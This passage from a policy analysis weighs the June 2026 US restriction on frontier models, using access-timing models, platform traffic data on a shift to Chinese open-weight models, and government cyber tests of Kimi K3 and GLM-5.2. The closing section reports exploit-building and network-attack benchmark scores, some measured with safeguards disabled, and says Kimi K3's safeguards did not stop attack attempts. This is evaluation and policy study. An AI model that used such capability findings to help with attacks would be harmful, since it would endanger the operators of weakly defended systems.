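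At the other extreme, a hostile state may already have an equivalent model. A restriction then takes nothing from that state, and is worthwhile only if it prevents enough other misuse or lasting damage to outweigh what defenders lose. This matters for the June directive because Lutnick justified it by citing the threat from foreign military intelligence services, the kind of adversary most likely to have a substitute.

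Commey's model makes the simplifying assumption that each group's wait is independent of the others', but a new open-weight model becomes available to everybody on the same day. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, adversaries, opportunists and defenders could all download them. Such releases narrow the gap between λ_S and λ_D, and they mean that the opportunists' rate is not near zero. However, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerators to run Kimi K3, which rules out most small defenders and most casual attackers. Because a group that can download a model may not be able to run it, Commey does not treat the measured capability lag of open-weight models as an estimate of either rate.

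### A head start for defenders

A developer can also stagger access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) defines "differential access" as shaping access to AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities to give defenders the advantage. It concedes that adversaries may still use open models just behind the frontier, steal an advanced model, or develop their own.

In Commey's defender-first window, selected defenders get the model immediately and everyone else gets it at time τ. The selected defenders gain a head start only if they have protected their systems before adversaries find a substitute and before general release. If they deploy protection at rate μ, the probability of this is:

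P = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The fraction is the chance that defenders beat adversaries in a race without a time limit. The bracketed expression is the chance that somebody finishes the race before general release.

Suppose defenders need two years on average to deploy protection (μ = 0.5), adversaries need three months to find a substitute (λ_S = 4), and the window lasts one year. Defenders then have about an 11% chance of a head start, and even an unlimited window would barely raise it. So when adversaries are fast, funding quicker repairs does more good than extending the restriction. With Commey's baseline rates, where defenders deploy in about five months and adversaries need just over a year, a one-year window gives defenders a head start about 70% of the time.

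Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, make a stronger case for early access. They model a week-by-week contest over software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. The researchers spread installation over nine weeks to match an industry average of about 63 days for fixing a flaw. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a way to exploit it, or work backwards from the patch once it ships.

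Because the defender has more steps to complete, giving both sides a better model does not help the defender much. In the simulations, moving both sides from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves the defender's losses almost unchanged. If only the defender gets Mythos Preview and the attacker stays with Claude Opus 4.6, the model before it, the frequency falls to 0.26 and the defender's losses shrink by more than a quarter. The team reran each step between successive models with varied capability estimates. In 80% to 95% of runs, the developer's best choice included some period of early access for the defender. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best early-access period in their main case was 24 weeks.

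The 24-week length is much less certain than the general advantage of giving defenders access first. Landolt and colleagues assume the attacker is limited to the older model for the whole window, whereas the attacker in Commey's model may find a substitute at any time. If open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, as the AI Security Institute estimated for cyber capabilities, they could do so before the window ends. The success rates for each step also come from five simulated experts, all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The best length also changes with the assumed cost of delaying a release.

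The June directive gave allied defenders no such head start. From 12 to 26 June, Mythos 5 was unavailable to nearly everyone. This is close to what Landolt and colleagues call an embargo, in which neither side has the new model and defenders gain no lead. Lutnick's second letter then gave the approved American organisations a head start, while allied ones had to keep waiting. Euronews reported in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, obtained Mythos 5 three months after selected partners first received it. The licence requirement was in force for less than three weeks of those three months, so it cannot explain the whole delay. At Commey's baseline rate, a sophisticated adversary has about a one-in-five chance of finding a substitute within three months.

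### Which policy wins in the simulations

To rank all four policies, Commey adds factors that the access formula leaves out: opportunistic misuse, the extra work that safeguards cause for legitimate users, the downside of irreversible releases, and wider benefits of access such as privacy, competition and local control. The fuller model also assumes that a large lead for attackers does disproportionately more harm than a small one.

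With the baseline values, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards, with controlled access third. Immediate publication is not the best choice in this baseline, even though adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. Commey cautions against treating the window's length as a recommendation, because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

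Commey then varied thirteen inputs together, in 2,048 combinations, and repeated this with narrower and wider ranges for each input. The table gives the share of combinations in which each policy came out best.

| Policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

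These shares count combinations of assumptions, so they are not probabilities, and a critic of restrictions cannot cite the 43.6% as evidence that open release is usually right. With the narrower ranges, controlled access is the best option in only 7.7% of combinations. With the wider ranges, it is best in almost as many combinations as safeguarded open weights.

Within the main ranges, the amount of opportunistic misuse affects the result much more than the speed of adversaries does. Controlled access wins 2.5% of the time in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. It wins 25.3% of the time when adversaries are slowest relative to defenders and 12.9% when they are fastest.

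The assumed benefits of openness also strongly affect the results. Commey's baseline gives open release with safeguards a benefit of 0.34 a year and controlled access only 0.08. The simulations vary the size of this gap but never reverse it. Controlled access wins 31.5% of the time where the gap is smallest and 6.5% where it is largest. Someone who doubts that open weights bring such benefits has good reason to rank controlled access higher than Commey's main results do.

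### What allies are asking for

Commey's alternative to control is to publish the weights, immediately or after a delay. The countries that lost access in June instead want to go on using a model that stays on its provider's computers. Woodward and Rogoyski advise such countries to negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. They also urge countries that produce frontier models to keep access open for allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders, even when restricting everyone else.

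Hosted access avoids the main drawbacks of publication because the provider keeps control of the model. In Commey's baseline, misuse under controlled access is 4% of what it is under minimally restricted release, and there is no penalty for irreversibility. So if allied defenders find substitutes more slowly than adversaries, the case for giving those defenders hosted access is stronger than the case for publishing the weights. Adversaries could still steal an ally's account or use it for distillation, which would raise λ_S.

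Commey's version of controlled access also has no separate terms for sudden withdrawal and discriminatory denial, which were at issue in June. Both enter only through two general terms, one for the benefits of controlled access and one for its rare large losses. A model of the June dispute would have to separate American from allied defenders and include the chance that allies lose access without warning.

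Commey's argument also conflicts with the critics' four-step argument. In Commey's model, a restriction does less damage when defenders switch quickly to a substitute, whereas in the four-step argument, switching causes the damage. If a Canadian firm replaces Fable 5 with GLM within a week, Commey would count the firm as a defender who was hardly delayed, but the critics would count it as a new user whom nobody supervises.

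Both objections to restriction can be right, but about different users. Software companies may switch easily to other models, while the defenders of a power grid may find none good enough. They would then be in the position Woodward and Rogoyski fear for whole countries, cut off from the best models while attackers have something close to them. A critic who relies on both objections therefore has to say which users can switch.

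### A simple displacement test

Commey's model does not calculate whether moving users from one AI model to another increases misuse. A simple test with invented numbers can illustrate what the answer depends on.

Suppose a government cuts off a hosted model on which users committed misuse at a rate m_h, meaning successful harmful uses per user per year. A share s of the blocked users moves to an open-weight model, where their rate is m_o. A share q stops using such models altogether. The rest move to another hosted model and continue at the old rate. Average misuse per blocked user was m_h before the restriction, and afterwards it is s·m_o + (1 − s − q)·m_h. Subtracting one from the other shows that misuse rises when:

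s(m_o − m_h) > q·m_h

The left side is the extra misuse by people who moved to the open-weight model, and the right side is the misuse that ended because people stopped. Dividing both sides by s·m_h shows how much worse the open-weight model has to be: m_o/m_h must exceed 1 + q/s.

Suppose 100,000 blocked users had together committed 100 misuses a year, or one per thousand users. After the block, 20% move to an open-weight model, 70% move to another hosted model and 10% stop. If the rate is two per thousand on the open-weight model and remains one per thousand on the other hosted models, the 20,000 open-weight users commit 40 misuses and the 70,000 hosted users commit 70. The total rises from 100 to 110.

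This result can reverse if misuses of the open-weight model are less severe. If the open-weight model is weaker and each misuse does half as much harm, those 40 misuses count as 20, and total harm falls from 100 to 90 even though the number of misuses rises. In general, if a misuse on the open-weight model does k times as much harm as one on the hosted model, total harm rises when s(k·m_o − m_h) > q·m_h, which in this example means k > 0.75.

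Usage data can help estimate s and q, and laboratory tests can provide evidence about m_o and k. Monitored alternatives of the kind Gomes describes would lower s, because more blocked users could switch to another supervised service. Gomes instead favours open weights with safeguards built into the computing hardware, a policy that would aim to lower m_o.

The rate m_o should describe the people who moved to open-weight models because of the restriction, not everyone who already uses them. Some existing users are attackers who chose those models because nobody was watching, and including them would make displacement look more dangerous than it is. For honest users, m_o is about the same as m_h, so restricting them does not raise misuse. The restriction raises misuse only if enough of the blocked users already wanted to cause harm and the hosted model's safeguards had been stopping them.

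The test covers only what the blocked users do, so it leaves out attacks that succeed because defenders lost a tool and attacks on honest companies whose new model is easier to trick. In the example with the weaker open-weight model, harm fell by the equivalent of ten misuses a year among 100,000 users. Eleven such attacks a year, each as severe as the original misuses, would make the restriction harmful overall.

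## Whether users moved to open-weight models, and why

The critics' second step is to predict that people who lose a hosted model, or stop trusting that they can keep it, will move to open-weight ones. The June shutdown was roughly a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for some people and not for others, and researchers compare the two groups. The shutdown came without warning, so users could not have prepared for it. Traffic to open-weight models grew during the 18 days, but it had been growing for well over a year and kept growing after Anthropic's models came back.

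### What the traffic figures count

Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to hundreds of models from one account. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes. Tokens are the units in which models read and write text, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. Vercel, a US cloud company, publishes monthly figures for a similar service called AI Gateway.

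Neither company's count covers the whole market. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) notes that OpenRouter's count leaves out consumer apps, models that companies run on their own computers, and requests sent directly to a developer or through a cloud platform. Neither count includes firms that download GLM and run it privately, which are the users the critics worry about most.

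Many of the requests that do appear in traffic data can still be supervised. When a customer uses GLM through OpenRouter, the company running the model could keep records or turn the customer away. *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) quotes Airbnb as saying that it runs its few Chinese models through "approved U.S.-based service providers." Traffic data can therefore show a move to open-weight models without showing a move to unsupervised use.

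### The rise before June

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that Chinese open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's weekly tokens rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Their share averaged 13% over the year to November 2025, slightly less than that of open-weight models from the rest of the world. Use jumped when developers released strong new models, such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and the gains lasted beyond the release weeks. Good open-weight models were therefore already gaining lasting use before the US government restricted access to frontier models.

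Chinese models of all kinds then overtook American ones. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* (Yang, 2026) reports that they processed more tokens than American models in the first two weeks of March 2026. By mid-April, Chinese open-weight laboratories accounted for more than half of the volume among OpenRouter's top nine, according to Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026). In late November, Yicai Global reported that Chinese models had led for 30 weeks in a row. Counting back from that report puts the start of the streak in the week ending 3 May, almost six weeks before the June directive.

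US companies took part in this rise. *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46% of US Enterprise Token* (Park, 2026) cites CNBC figures showing that Chinese models processed 4.5% of American firms' tokens on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025, and at least 30% in every week from 8 February 2026.

Vercel's customers shifted later and faster. DeepSeek's share of the gateway's tokens rose from less than 1% in April to 17% in May, after it released its V4 models, according to a summary in Plushcap's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). That gain of about 16 percentage points, all of it before the directive, is larger than any change on either service in June.

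### Two readings of June

Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* argues that the shutdown led more companies to adopt Chinese models, because Washington's turn towards control made a sudden loss of service much more likely. Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the last week of June, more than double their level at the end of May and 78% more than American models.

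The growth is real, but it does not establish that lost access caused it. The comparison starts at the end of May, two weeks before anyone lost access. Total traffic was also rising, and a vendor in a growing market can process far more tokens without gaining market share. The headline is about US firms, but the token figures compare American and Chinese models across the whole platform.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an independent blogger's study of OpenRouter data, gives weekly shares. It reports that Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points, mainly to Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM. The table below totals these shares by group, in per cent. Anthropic switched the models off on the fourth day of the second week.

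| Vendor | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8 | 67.6 | 62.5 | 59.1 |
| All five Chinese vendors | 66.8 | 67.6 | 67.2 | 65.8 |

The five Chinese vendors together held about two-thirds of the traffic both before the shutdown and at the end of June. Between the second week and the fourth, Z.ai gained 6.7 percentage points, while the other four lost a combined 8.5. On these figures, Z.ai's GLM took its new traffic largely from other Chinese models.

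The data are rough. The eight vendors' shares add up to 99.8% in the first week but only 95.2% in the last, so the coverage seems to have shifted. With each week rescaled to 100%, the Chinese vendors' share over the four weeks is 66.9%, 67.7%, 69.3% and 69.1%, a rise of about two points.

Z.ai's zeros are also wrong, apparently because its row includes only GLM-5.2. According to the study's own daily figures, the company's older model, GLM-5.1, was processing about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. That is about 0.44 trillion a week, or 1.8% of that week's total of 24 trillion. With both models included, Z.ai's share rose 5.5 points over the month, from about 1.8% to about 7.3%.

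Even the totals are in doubt. The study counts 29 trillion tokens for 9 to 15 June, while Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reports OpenRouter's own figure for the week ending 15 June as 47.1 trillion. The study leaves out the tokens that models generate in reply, but these make up too little of most traffic to explain the gap. The table can rule out a sudden ten-point jump in the Chinese share, but it can't show whether the share rose slightly or not at all.

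Anthropic's loss also looks smaller, at 1.5 points, when measured from the week before Fable 5 launched. The study instead measures it from a 20.7% share that includes the launch, when many people were trying the model. Had Anthropic kept that share, it would have processed about one trillion more tokens in the last week of June. If all of those tokens had gone to Chinese models instead, they would have made up about a twentieth of the 21 trillion that the five Chinese vendors processed by the same count.

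### The arrival of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released its new model within days of the directive, but accounts of the date differ because the company launched it in stages. The R Street Institute puts the release on the day after the directive. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% in Hong Kong on Monday, 15 June, on news of the model (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). Developers could use it through an API from 16 June, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and *Quantitative Analysis* dates the publication of the weights to 17 June.

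The staging left a short gap in which users had lost Fable 5 and could not yet get GLM-5.2 on OpenRouter. During that gap, GLM-5.1's traffic fell from its usual 63 billion tokens a day to 42 billion on Saturday and 36 billion on Sunday, before partly recovering to 50 billion on Monday. When GLM-5.2 arrived on Tuesday, GLM-5.1's traffic rose to 231 billion tokens, perhaps because software sent requests there when the new model was unavailable, or because developers were trying both. A week later GLM-5.2 was handling about 300 billion tokens a day and GLM-5.1 about 30 billion.

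If losing Fable 5 had been enough to send people to Z.ai, some should have arrived during those three days. Instead, they came when there was something new to try. This is the clearest evidence in the daily data, though it covers one vendor and mostly a weekend. People who lost Fable 5 may also have thought GLM-5.1 too weak to replace it, and some could have gone to DeepSeek or back to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous top model.

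The launch of Kimi K3 helps show how GLM-5.2 might have done without the shutdown. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5 returned. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), Kimi models' total volume on the gateway more than quadrupled that month. Older Kimi models lost little traffic, so most of the demand was new to Moonshot. A strong open-weight model could evidently attract heavy use even when every major American model was available.

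The shutdown may still have helped GLM-5.2 somewhat. *Quantitative Analysis* describes how Reuters and other outlets covered the ban and the Chinese model as one story, which gave Z.ai free publicity. On Vercel's gateway, the number of customers trying GLM-5.2 grew much faster than the number of tokens they sent it. This is consistent with many customers trying the model out of curiosity, which either the ban or the model itself could have prompted.

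### Why the shutdown is a weak experiment

Few people had come to depend on the models they lost. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than four days, and on Vercel's gateway it had reached 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. Only a few partners had access to Mythos 5. *Quantitative Analysis* cites the research firm Forrester's view that companies had not had time to build Fable 5 deeply into their systems. A shutdown of Opus 4.8 would have provided far more evidence of how users react.

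Users who lost Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8 or another company's hosted model. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, about the same as in April, and returned to 65% in July.

The experiment also has no control group, because Americans lost access along with foreigners. A change in June could equally have been caused by something else that happened that month, such as rising prices. Digital Today reports that several US companies switched away from flat-rate subscriptions, which makes heavy use more expensive. On Vercel's gateway, the price per token of the leading closed models rose by about 12% in June.

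Token counts are a poor guide to how many people switched. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) attributes most of the year's growth to agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task and resend the same files and instructions each time. In October the average agent request contained 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a request from a person. One company that points its agents at DeepSeek can therefore use more tokens than a great many people who stay with Claude.

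Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same work. *Quantitative Analysis* gives about 42,000 tokens per task for GLM-5.2, 41,000 for Opus 4.8 and 16,000 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When a developer moves a job from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2, the Chinese token total therefore rises by more than two and a half times as much as the American total falls.

Some Chinese models are not open-weight, and some open-weight models come from other countries. Aubakirova and colleagues sorted models by both origin and openness, but the weekly rankings that journalists quote usually sort them only by country. The two categories overlap heavily. In OpenRouter's 2026 data, seven of the ten biggest open-weight developers are Chinese, and those seven account for 83% of open-weight tokens, according to *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技.

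One finding from Vercel comes closer to tracking individual customers. When Fable 5 returned, its daily volume went back almost exactly to the level before the shutdown, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before. Vercel concludes that the work returned but the customers were different. This does not show that the early users had left for open-weight models. If ten teams used Fable 5 in June and all ten came back in July along with ninety new ones, nine in ten would still be new. Measuring displacement requires the proportion of June's teams that moved to an open-weight model and stayed there (the share *s* in the displacement test described earlier), which Vercel presumably has the records to calculate.

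### After access returned

Open-weight laboratories' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 11% in April to 29% in June, or about nine points a month before and during the shutdown. It rose another seven points in July, after the shutdown, to 36%. If lost access alone had caused the shift, it should have slowed or reversed in July, but the return of Fable 5 made little visible difference.

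August brought a bigger jump. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models' daily share on Vercel's gateway was 28.4% on 24 June, in the middle of the shutdown, and reached a record 62% on 22 August, more than seven weeks after it ended. (Vercel's monthly figures may be lower partly because they count only four laboratories that serve their own models.)

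The open-weight share of tokens on OpenRouter also rose through the autumn. It was 31% in the first week of December 2025, 73% in the week of 9 November 2026 and 78% two weeks later. In OpenRouter's weekly rankings, Chinese models handled 61.2 trillion tokens and American models 21.8 trillion in the week to 13 September, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives 86.7 trillion and 19 trillion for the week to 11 October. In the week to 22 November the figures were 111.2 trillion and 19.2 trillion, but these cover only the nine most-used models and so miss much American use.

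If price and quality were driving the change, one would expect growth to continue, but a lasting loss of trust could also explain it. A company that decided in June never to depend on a single American model might have spent the summer testing others and moved its work in August. To attribute the later growth to distrust, one would want some sign that growth was stronger among the people with most reason to fear another cut-off, or among customers of the company that Washington had targeted.

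The second of these can be checked, and the evidence is against it. Google lost the most share on Vercel's gateway, although the government had not restricted its models. Its share of tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 24% in June and 11% in July. DeepSeek took most of what Google lost, largely in personal assistants and other consumer products. Anthropic's share slipped only from 32% in June to 30% in July. A buyer worried about politics might distrust all American companies equally, but it would be odd for that worry to hurt Google more than Anthropic.

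### What companies pay for

The shift to open-weight models looks much smaller when measured by spending than by tokens. On OpenRouter, closed models still received nearly three-quarters of spending in 2026. On Vercel's gateway, open-weight laboratories received less than 4% of spending in each month from April to June, then 8.6% in July. Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for over 90% of that increase, with models that cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. Customers had started spending significant sums on open-weight models for harder work, some of which had previously gone to closed models.

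Ramp, a US company that handles other businesses' card payments and expenses, can see which AI providers its customers pay. As a stand-in for open-weight use, it tracks payments to model-serving platforms, which offer many models, including Chinese and open-weight ones. The share of businesses buying any AI that paid for such a platform rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 5.8% in June, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), then to 6.1% in July and 6.4% in August.

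That is a rise of about 0.25 points a month until June and about 0.3 points a month afterwards, with no jump around the shutdown. The measure can overcount users of open-weight models, because these platforms also sell closed models and some customers may use only those. It also misses businesses that download weights and run them on their own machines, and businesses that already had an account and moved more of their work to Chinese models.

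Ramp's customers were also adding suppliers more than replacing them. Of the businesses that paid for a model-serving platform in June, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. These businesses had a median AI bill of $248 per employee, compared with $10.59 for all businesses that bought AI. In the month of the shutdown, Anthropic's share of US businesses rose by 1.4 points to 42.4%, and it kept rising in July and August. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian writes in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that first-time buyers still chose American developers.

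In the month after Fable 5 came back, it made up only 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there. Kharazian concludes that most businesses did not think the extra performance was worth the price. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that AI spending per employee fell in August among the biggest spenders, and attributes this to price cuts, cheaper American models and perhaps summer holidays, rather than to Chinese or open-weight models.

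Pollsters questioned 400 US decision-makers between 8 and 26 September for Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on business spending on AI, and found wider use of open-weight models. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it has an interest in how the market appears. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news article about the results, reports that the open-weight share rose from 11% to 19% in a year and that 89% of American companies' spending on open-weight models went to Chinese ones.

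Z.ai's GLM, which arrived during the shutdown and got the publicity, took only 11% of the open-weight spending. Moonshot's Kimi took 61%, although Moonshot's big release came after Fable 5's return. DeepSeek took 15%.

### The reasons companies give

Users who moved to open-weight models most often cite price. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, moved much of its AI work to GLM and Kimi. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote on 27 June that the switch and other measures had cut the company's AI spending "nearly in half." Fable 5 was offline that day, but Armstrong gave cost as the reason. Andy Fang, the chief technology officer of the delivery company DoorDash, said it had also saved money by giving "lower-level work" to Kimi, and that quality had improved.

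The differences in list price are large. In July, Gordon gave these prices for a million tokens of output.

| Model | US dollars per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 50.00 |
| Kimi K3 | 15.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.87 |

In June, Gordon gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's price as $3.48, exactly four times as much, so DeepSeek had probably cut the price or offered a discount in between.

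List prices exaggerate some of the savings from switching to open-weight models. Agents read much more than they write, and OpenRouter's average price for output is about 28 times its price for input that the provider has stored from an earlier request. A company's bill therefore depends heavily on how much its agents reread and how well the provider stores it. Savings also depend on how many tokens each model uses per task. GLM-5.2 costs about a fifth as much per token as Opus 4.8 and uses roughly the same number of tokens, so nearly all of the saving remains. GPT-5.5 needs far fewer tokens than GLM-5.2, so a much larger share of the saving is lost in that comparison.

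Many users also say they do not need the best model. In *Meet the American techies who don’t care where ‘good enough’ AI models* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026), Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina, says that more than 90% of people do not need Mythos or Fable. He prefers DeepSeek for finding sales leads. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, could use both Fable and Kimi K3 when he switched much of his daily work to Kimi K3 within days of its launch, because it seemed "snappier" than Fable.

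The other common motive is control. Open weights let a company train the model further on its own data, keep that data away from an AI developer that might compete with it, and avoid relying on one supplier. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) describes two firms that have built on Chinese weights. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, trained Kimi K3 further and says the result beats Fable 5 on complex legal tasks. Thomson Reuters developed a model from Alibaba's Qwen to review documents, a task for which it had previously used Claude.

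These are real cases of substitution, and Thomson Reuters, which is based in Toronto, is the kind of customer the critics have in mind. But its chief technology officer, Joel Hron, attributed the decision to lower cost and the value of specialising a model, and did not mention the risk of losing access.

The people who stress the danger of withdrawal mostly sell alternatives or advise buyers. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, it said frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment." TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing several models, warned against depending on a single provider. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommended that companies check for export-control risk before they buy. Such advice may well have changed decisions, and a chief executive who wants to reassure investors has good reason to talk about savings rather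 than political risk. Stated reasons are therefore weak evidence either way, but many named customers cite price and few cite fear of withdrawal.

Some of the distrust after the shutdown was directed at Anthropic. *Quantitative Analysis* tracked comments on Hacker News and Reddit and found that anger at the government peaked on 12 June and then faded. By 2 July, complaints about Anthropic had become more common. Fable 5 had returned with a weekly usage cap and a plan to charge by credits, and it now routed some programming requests to Opus 4.8. A developer who left at that point might have been reacting to Anthropic's new terms as much as to the government's actions.

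### American and foreign users

American companies' use of Chinese models rose further in July, but sources disagree about how much. In early July, CNBC reported a weekly peak of 46% of US firms' tokens on OpenRouter. Gordon gives 57% for one week in July, and Fortune (2026) calls 58% in the middle of the month a record. But eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites an estimate of 63% for the first week of July, which contradicts Fortune's record and is hard to reconcile with CNBC's peak. The counts probably define US firms differently. Fable 5 was available again during the periods covered by all the July figures above CNBC's peak.

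These American firms are in a democratic country, so their choices matter to the critics' conclusion. But they are the users least exposed to an order about foreigners. If they moved to Chinese models in such numbers, something that affects them as much as anyone, such as price, must explain a large part of the trend.

Aubakirova and colleagues found that more than half of OpenRouter's use came from outside the United States, judging by customers' billing addresses. OpenRouter could therefore measure how much further foreigners moved towards open-weight models by comparing, for example, Canadian, German and Japanese customers with American ones before and after 12 June. A widening gap in open-weight use would support the claim about trust. The comparison would be stronger without Chinese customers, who had never had official access to Claude.

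Fortune's figures allow only a rough comparison between American and foreign users. Chinese models accounted for somewhat more than 60% of tokens across the whole platform in the summer, compared with 58% among US firms. Foreign customers as a group therefore cannot have relied on Chinese models vastly more than US firms did, unless other American users relied on them much less. Because the figures cover only one point in time, they don't show which group changed more after the directive.

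Gordon reports only analysts' expectations about foreign buyers. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, predicted in June that companies and governments would "definitely be exploring options", including the French developer Mistral, the Canadian developer Cohere and Chinese open-weight models. George Chen, of the Asia Group, another consultancy, said in July that the restriction had "really backfired" and asked how Singapore or India could cope with such uncertainty. Neither analyst named a buyer that had switched.

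An early response from one allied government, Japan, was to consider another hosted American model rather than an open-weight one. Japanese institutions were among those with access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Within days of losing it, according to Gordon, Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences. That switch would leave Japan just as exposed to the next directive. A government that wanted to reduce this exposure would need time to test other models, find computing power and rewrite contracts, so its decision might not appear in traffic data until long after the summer of 2026.

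## Laboratory tests of open-weight models' abilities and safeguards

A company that replaces Claude with GLM or Kimi gets a model with different abilities and different safeguards against misuse, and both matter to the critics' argument. Most public measurements come from two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's CAISI. Commerce openly promotes American AI, so CAISI's findings are more convincing where AISI or a private group has found the same.

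### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, soon after Moonshot launched it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the model's results on two tests of attacking computer systems.

ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the percentage of 16 possible achievements the model reaches across all the flaws. Crashing the program is among the easier ones, and the hardest is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

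Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The American models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. It imitates a company with about 20 machines, and a full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of reliability, and the 95% confidence interval for Kimi K3's success rate runs from under 1% to about 45%.

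The simulated company was also easier to attack than most real ones. The model started with access to the company's network, which nobody was defending, and setting off alarms had no consequences. The designers had made sure there was a way to complete the attack. The two institutes conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone has given it access and told it to attack.

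The tests used American models with system-level safeguards, such as the filters that screen requests, switched off, because refusals would otherwise have hidden what the models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison is therefore a fair guide to what an intelligence service could do with a stolen, unfiltered model, but it overstates the help that an ordinary customer could get from a hosted model with its safeguards on. An attacker with a Claude account might get less help than one with a copy of Kimi K3, even though Claude is the stronger model.

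The gap also depends on which American models one chooses. Two weeks earlier, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that Anthropic announced in April, and with two models that anyone could buy. The table gives scores in per cent, again with the American models' system-level safeguards turned off.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
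|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting software in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, much closer to the scores of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which stayed online in June, than to the newest models' 76.2%. The two sets of scores are not exactly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored about three points higher in the joint assessment. GLM-5.2 is about as good as Opus 4.8 at answering science questions but clearly worse at difficult programming, although Z.ai claims that its coding ability lies between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's own software-rewriting test is not public, so developers could not have trained their models on the answers.

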